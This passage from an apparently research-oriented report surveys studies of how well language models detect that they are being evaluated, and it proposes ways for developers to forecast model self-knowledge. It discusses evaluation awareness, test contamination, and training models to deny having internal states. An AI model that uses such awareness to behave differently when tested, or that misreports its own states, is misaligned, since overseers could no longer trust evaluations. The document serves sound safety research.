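Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes of each model family, including Qwen, and found no such law. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the probe's best AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.79, fell to 0.69 at 7B and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2B to 0.59 at 27B. The probe's AUROC was also a poor predictor of how accurately a model answered when asked directly. The probe did best on Llama 3.2 1B, with an AUROC of 0.87, but that model's own answers were right only 51% of the time.

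Larger models seem to be better at telling tests from real use when asked directly, but size seems to help less than post-training. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify conversations as one or the other. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size. Training a base model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17, as much as making it roughly 5 to 270 times larger. Some of this was only recognition of formatting. When the researchers varied the format separately from the purpose of the conversation, the Gemma 2 9B assistant's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.51, about chance.

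*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and found that the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic. Anthropic's gain is hard to interpret because its oldest model was also from its smallest tier. Giving every model the same set of questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than OpenAI's whole gain. Differences in how the models were questioned could therefore have produced or hidden a trend that small.

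Later work supports the broad claim that newer frontier models recognise tests better, but not a power law that a developer could use to predict how well the next model will do. There is the same reason to doubt a new curve fitted to any single self-knowledge test until someone has tried it on more model sizes, other model families and a different readout.

### Why a trend in self-knowledge may break

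Post-training can raise or lower self-knowledge within a single generation. In the OLMo experiments, reversing the preferences turned a positive score into a negative one. A developer that changes its preference data for unrelated reasons could move its next model well above or below the trend.

Deliberate training could have a larger effect. A single trained vector sharply raised Gemma's detection rate, so a company that trains for accurate self-reports may achieve them much sooner than the trend suggests. The date would then depend mostly on when the company decides to do so, which its own staff can forecast far better than outsiders. A company could also train its models to deny having internal states. Scores on the plain test would then fall while scores under strong elicitation might keep rising, which is another reason to track both.

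Published tests can also end up in training data. A model that has read about concept injection can learn what a convincing report sounds like and which words researchers tend to inject, though not whether a particular trial has an injection. Control trials and new concepts guard against this. For tests with fixed questions, Manek checked whether models could complete each question from its first 60%, and whether the questions were unusually predictable to them. Neither check found signs of memorisation, but Manek points out that these checks wouldn't detect the effect of reading a lot of general discussion about AI evaluations.

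### A procedure for developers

Nobody has tried the whole of the following procedure on self-knowledge. Some steps have worked for other abilities, and others are proposals.

After fixing the target, the developer should rerun old tests on old and new models with equal effort. Li and colleagues show how to do this without giving every model the same prompt. They used a fifth of the conversations to choose up to five questions for each model from a shared pool of 20. In their validation tests, the chosen questions did as well as or better than a fixed set on the remaining conversations. The developer should also use more than one answer format, because requiring a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" answer suppressed detection in Gemma but not in the larger Qwen3-235B. One proposal is to keep old models available for these reruns, since a new elicitation method can't otherwise be applied to the whole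 series.

Each run should record detection, false alarms, naming, coherence and the probability of "yes" separately, since a combined score can hide early progress. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* provides good evidence for this step, because it found that detection and naming can change separately. The developer could also record how many fine-tuning examples each model needs to reach a fixed detection rate. If that number fell from 10,000 to 1,000 to 100 over three generations, the next model might need hardly any. This use of fine-tuning is a proposal, and Hahami and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with it.

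The developer can test its forecasting method without waiting for a new model by hiding the newest results and predicting them from the older ones. Ruan and colleagues did this for standard benchmarks, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* used the same approach to compare six methods. A method isn't worth using if it can't beat the simple forecast that the next model will score the same as the last one.

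*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which tested early warnings on small training runs with forecasts registered in advance, also recommends deliberately training some models in a way that prevents the ability from developing, then counting how often the warning signal goes off anyway. OLMo's training with randomly assigned preferences is close to such a run for concept injection, since it left the model at about chance. Large developers rarely have such runs because they train each frontier model only once. The paper also warns that most worrying abilities have no known internal precursor, and that changing the training recipe can make a warning system less well calibrated. Gemma's gates and evidence carriers are a possible precursor for concept injection, but nobody has shown that they give advance notice.

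The developer should then register its forecasts before testing the new model and score them afterwards. If the forecasts give 80% ranges, about 80% of those ranges should contain the true result. Checking this takes a fair number of forecasts, because a forecaster whose ranges contain the true result only half the time still has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. Forecasting each component and each model separately would build a record faster, though the errors won't be independent. Registering forecasts is well tested in other fields, but using it for AI self-knowledge is still a proposal.

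The forecast should be a range of dates, because even perfect knowledge of the average trend wouldn't give an exact date for one model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia, a series of open models, using ten copies of each size trained from different random starting points. The same ability appeared at different times in different copies. It appeared earlier on average in larger models, and in some small copies it never appeared.

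In the worked example, 1,000 trials per model gave a range of four to seven generations. If a generation takes four to eight months, the forecast is 16 to 56 months, or April 2028 to August 2031 if made in December 2026. This range accounts only for sampling error and the pace of releases. The developer should separately state the probability that the trend levels off below 95%, and how the range would change if it trained models for the ability directly.

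A developer that argues a model is safe because it lacks self-knowledge should plan around the early end of the date range forecast under strong elicitation, because someone may find a prompt that works better. A developer that wants to rely on a model's reports about itself should plan around the late end of the range forecast for the elicitation it will use, and should still wait for the model to pass the test first.
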